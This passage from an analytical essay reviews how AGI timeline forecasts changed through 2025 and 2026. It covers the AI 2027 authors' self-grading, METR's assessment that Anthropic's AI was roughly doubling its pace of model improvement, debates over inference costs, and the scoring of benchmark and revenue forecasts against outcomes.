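By August the authors preferred a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that this factor was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of about 20. That amount would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This method avoids arguments about infinite horizons, but it depends on a reliable figure for the current speed-up, and estimates ranged from barely above 1 in a METR experiment to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff.

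Both forecasts of when the milestone will arrive are conditional. The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors acknowledged in August that their earlier forecasts had been unclear about such conditions.

### How the scenario compared with events

The scenario contains many dated predictions, which gave its authors another way to check their forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is averaged by category, and counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

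AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on the software repair test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model in which coding was automated on the scenario's schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the misdrawn graph that titotal had criticised. The forecasting model was therefore roughly right, but readers who judged the forecast by the published graph would have thought it was failing.

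By August 2026 the authors had raised their estimate of actual progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace. Some events in the scenario had not happened. For instance, China had not merged its AI companies into a single state-led effort. The authors chose the measures and did the grading themselves, and one measure, the speed-up of AI research, was their own estimate. They had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, which alone put actual progress behind the scenario's schedule.

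### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence on that speed-up came out on 5 November 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

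The comparison period begins at about the time Epoch AI's capabilities index started to rise faster, so METR's doubling is in addition to the faster growth that accompanied reasoning models.

The published measurement behind the estimate uses Anthropic's own version of that index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, 1.9 overstates the acceleration.

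Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but it warned that much of that material had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR takes no payment for such work, but outsiders still can't check its reasoning on the 80%.

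Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, drew the strongest conclusion. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

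Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. If algorithms account for half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the algorithmic speedup, which requires four to nine times the labour. She then raises the labour estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

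That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its wording, and people's difficulty in judging such effects. The calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, the same assumptions require algorithms to improve 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast and labour to be about three times as productive, before accounting for easy ideas running out.

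If the acceleration compounds, with better AI building better AI faster, Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That makes continued acceleration more credible, but a company might not see a bottleneck before reaching it.

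The AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo was the most bullish of the group, but three months earlier his version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, its working definition of AGI, will arrive before 2028.

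The condition about deliberate slowdowns has some practical relevance. In September, while METR was still at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement.

To get the new dates, the authors kept only the runs of their model in which AI had produced a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But such runs had been very unlikely under the model, and the authors could not say with confidence why it had been wrong. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The methods point to roughly the same period, but most of them start from METR's estimate or from data and staff reports supplied by Anthropic, so an error in those figures would affect many of the dates at once.

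## Were the shorter forecasts warranted?

A year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, many forecasters had decided they had been too excited about reasoning models. They had specific technical reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

### The doubts of 2025

Wiblin recalls that by late 2025, reasoning models' gains on problems with checkable answers had mostly not carried over to messier work, despite hopes that they would. The models had become much better at logic and coding, but not at booking a flight or organising an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened their own timeline, because such a carry-over had been one plausible route to very fast progress.

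Developers partly got around the problem by training models directly on longer and more practical tasks. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, describes uneven results. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025, the best models beat the human experts about 40% of the time. By July 2026, the graders were AI models, and they preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. AI graders may favour AI work, although less than a year earlier they had preferred the humans' answers.

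Whole jobs are much harder for AI than coding tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending machine business, the models available in mid-2025 turned $500 into about $1,000, and those available a year later turned it into about $10,000. The test's creators think a good human player would make over $60,000. The company Andon Labs also put AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI manager hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the AI managed badly. Wiblin concludes that AI is getting better at messy work, but that nobody has a measure of whether the gap between that work and coding is growing or shrinking.

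Forecasters also worried about cost. In January 2026 Wiblin thought that more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models had come from letting them think for longer, and that companies did not have enough chips to keep repeating that gain. This view relied on work by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord calculated an hourly cost by dividing the amount a model needs to spend to reach its 50% time horizon on METR's tasks by the length of that horizon. For o3 this was about $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half, compared with $120 for a human software engineer, and o3 would still fail half the time. At its most economical, on shorter tasks, o3 cost about $40 an hour. If hourly costs kept rising, METR's trend would show what AI could do at almost any price, and affordable AI would fall further behind that trend. Ord warned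 that the OpenAI prices were estimates based on o1 and could be several times too high.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also used METR's data and got a very different answer. According to Wiblin, it found that a successful AI run costs about 3% of what it would cost to pay a person for the same task, and that this share has not risen as tasks have become longer. If the person earns $120 an hour, a one-hour task would cost $3.60 to run.

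Much of the difference comes from the method. Ord divides the spending limit a model needs to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. This overstates the hourly cost, because the limit has to cover the model's most expensive successes, some of which are on tasks much longer than the horizon. Redwood's figure is too low in that it leaves out failed runs, but if a failure costs as much as a success, counting failures at the 50% horizon only doubles the figure to 6%.

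A company's AI bill can therefore rise without AI becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that bigger tasks take more work for people too. Spending growth is unsustainable only if AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost. Wiblin found this persuasive and largely withdrew the cost argument in July.

Prices also fall after a model comes out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls roughly five- to tenfold each year. Even if o3 did cost $350 an hour, the same performance would cost $35 to $70 an hour a year later, well below the human rate. The estimate relies on benchmarks, where small, cheap models tend to look better than they are.

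Ord's other argument was that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently. In OpenAI's charts, o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Because the second gain was roughly half the first, Ord concluded that matching the effect of 100 times as much thinking would take 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and plotted only a few points. Training methods have probably improved since then.

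The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected more broadly that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines had predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines had predicted. One likely reason was that models don't learn on the job. A new employee gets much better over the first few months, whereas a model's performance soon levels off.

AI then became far more useful without any visible progress on this problem. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. By July 2026 the figure was $100 billion, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Customers don't spend that much on impressive demonstrations, but they may be paying for help with parts of a job, not a replacement worker. Patel has at least changed his mind about the date, and now expects superintelligence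 by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Coding agents and the results of 2026

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying the new coding agents, he compared them to a "powerful alien tool" and said they were shaking up the whole profession. Wiblin thinks the main cause of the change was Claude Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers found they could leave to work alone on a sizeable project.

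As far as Wiblin can tell, Anthropic achieved this with more computing power and more reinforcement learning, not a new idea. Small gains in reliability can sharply raise an agent's success rate on long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the job 37% of the time. Increasing its accuracy on each step to 99.9% raises that to 90%.

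Anthropic then published figures on its own use of AI. Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged, and its success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. The figures for research judgement were less impressive. Claude Mythos suggested a better direction 64% of the time in cases where Anthropic's researchers thought they had chosen badly, but only 20% of the time where they thought they had chosen well.

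By July, Wiblin had shortened his timeline by about a year. He now thought full automation of AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028.

Some of Wiblin's reasons for caution were out of date by November. In May an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but Wiblin was unsure what to make of it and was a little surprised that AI hadn't already achieved more in mathematics. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for a result like the one in September. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because finding a new idea seemed much harder than solving a difficult problem with a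 known answer. However, computers can check much of the work in mathematics, so these results are better evidence that AI can be original than that it can run a café.

Wiblin had also read Anthropic's data as showing that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that this was a fair reading of the public models but does not fit once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR, whose assessment covered those models, estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before.

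### How one researcher's forecast changed

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published his probabilities and reasons at each stage, so readers can see what evidence changed a well-informed forecaster's views. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He thought developers might scale up reinforcement learning so fast that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August.

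GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours, and Greenblatt lowered his estimate from 25% to about 15%. Progress had been somewhat faster than average but had included no large jumps, even though companies had trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. He now expected the horizon to double every 170 days. At that rate, AI would take another four years to reach 80% success on month-long tasks. He expected AI to automate research engineering more than a year after that, and research as a whole later still.

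That November he also expected Anthropic's forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 to prove clearly wrong. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he predicted that by then AI would instead succeed more often than not at tasks that take a research engineer a full day.

The forecast put the eight-hour horizon about six months too late, since METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours in early 2026. The 170-day doubling time was also too long. It implied a two-week horizon around the start of 2028, but AI had already reached about one working week by autumn 2026.

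Greenblatt changed direction in April 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he gave full automation by the end of 2028 a chance of about 26%. That was almost the same as his first estimate, though 15 fewer months remained. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he had run experiments with a program that coordinates AI agents. After he spent an hour or two writing instructions, the agents did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work on two large software projects.

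The results of those projects were easy to check. The AI could write tests, see what failed and try again, so a bad decision rarely ruined the work. On an AI research task that depended more on good ideas, the same program made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. Greenblatt counted this as evidence for longer timelines. AI had poor judgement about what was worth doing, and its judgement was improving much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

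Even the April revision seems to have been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while the AI 2027 team derived a factor of 1.7 from METR's assessment. Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast was a reasonable response to a disappointing few months, but he was wrong to expect growth to fall back towards its older, slower rate.

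### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the predicted date passes, but many people also made forecasts that can now be checked. Epoch AI compared the results for 2025 with the median forecasts from AI Digest's survey of 421 people.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
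| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified. The large error was in the revenue forecast, which was too low partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. Even tripling the correct figure, though, would have given only about $19 billion.

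AI Digest's questions largely concerned the assumptions behind scenarios like AI 2027. A respondent who answered them accurately could still be wrong about when AGI will arrive. Respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. Their predictions were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

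People can also agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. An important part of their disagreement is how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI.

Todd reviewed a longer period in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters, which Todd joined in August 2025. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, more bullish than most forecasts. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours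 by the end of 2026, but it reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right.

Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies passed that by July. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion at that point.

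Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in the nine months to spring 2026, both its experts and its superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact.

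Company leaders look much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions. By August it had settled five predictions and marked four as missed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The two verdicts are compatible, because the ledger marks a prediction as missed even if it comes true a few months late. Coding agents became widely useful around the end of 2025, and Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's merged code by mid-2026.

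The choice of questions affects Todd's results too. Todd decided which forecasts to review, and the largest surprises were in mathematics and coding, where reinforcement learning works best. Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. People who shortened their forecasts after o3 were closer to the truth about capabilities and revenue than those who expected a slowdown in late 2025, but these scores can't show how far away AGI is.

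### The remaining case for longer timelines

Someone can accept that AI is already accelerating AI research and still expect AGI to take longer than the newest forecasts suggest. The evidence for a large acceleration comes mainly from METR's assessment of one company, Anthropic. According to FutureSearch (2026), Google DeepMind states in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon that the model has reached neither of the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch put the chance that Google DeepMind reports crossing one by the end of 2027 at about 31%. Companies define such thresholds differently, so Google DeepMind's statement doesn't contradict METR's assessment, but it is a reason not to assume that every leading developer is moving at Anthropic's pace.

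The acceleration might also not last. A week after the assessment, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that the assessment had made automated AI research seem much closer, but that rapid acceleration afterwards was far from inevitable. A twofold speed-up shows that AI labour can help considerably even with limited computing power for experiments, but computing power could still become a bottleneck later, when AI researchers are plentiful and chips are not. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, so discoveries could slow if companies can't keep making those runs bigger. Davidson acknowledges that METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks is evidence against such a slowdown.

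Chips could become a tighter limit around 2030. Wiblin points out that AI companies have expanded partly by taking chips and memory that would have gone into phones and computers. By about 2030 they will be using a huge share of the world's supply, and further growth will require more factories. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, progress will probably slow. In July, Wiblin still thought there was a very real chance that AGI would take until the mid-2030s.

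Judgement is the hardest problem to put a date on. Outsiders still don't know how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other kinds of work. If the effect is weak, AI could be far better than people at coding and mathematics and still be mediocre at running a small business or choosing a research programme. AI that had automated most of AI research might find ways to train the missing skills quickly. But the results of a business or research decision can take months or years to appear, and faster researchers can't shorten that wait much.
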